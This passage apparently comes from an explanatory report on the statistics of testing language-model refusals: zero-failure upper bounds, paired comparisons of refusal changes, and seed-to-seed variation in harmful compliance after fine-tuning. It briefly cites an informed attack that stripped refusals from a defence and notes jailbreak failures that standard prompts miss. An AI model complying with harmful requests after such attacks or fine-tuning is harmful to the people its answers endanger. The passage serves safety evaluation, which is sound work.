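The true rate of harmful answers could therefore be almost 6%. A service that received 10,000 such requests could give nearly 600 harmful answers, even though the model refused every test prompt. For larger tests with no harmful answers, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

| Prompts, with no harmful answers | Highest rate not ruled out |
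|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The same limit applies to refusals. Lee and colleagues used 50 prompts for their informed attack on the repair, so the true refusal rate could be several percent even though they measured 0.00. This uncertainty barely affects their conclusion, because a defence that preserves 5% of refusals has still failed, but it would seriously weaken a claim that a module is safe. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the model will receive, so no number of standard prompts can rule out failures on jailbreak prompts.

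Comparing two cells of the grid is easier if both models get the same prompts. Suppose a task module lowers the number of refusals from 95 to 90 out of 100. If five prompts changed from refusal to compliance and none changed the other way, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time. If eight changed one way and three the other, the overall drop would be the same, but the probability would be 23%. Reporting the changes in both directions is therefore more informative than reporting only the two refusal rates.

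Harmful compliance varies between training runs, and testing with more prompts doesn't reduce that variation. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset three times with different random seeds. The rate of harmful compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations, only some seeds crossed the 10-point threshold for weakened refusal. Anyone claiming that a training method is safe therefore has to test several modules made with it. An operator who has downloaded one finished module can spend the whole testing budget on running more prompts on it, because that is the module people will use.
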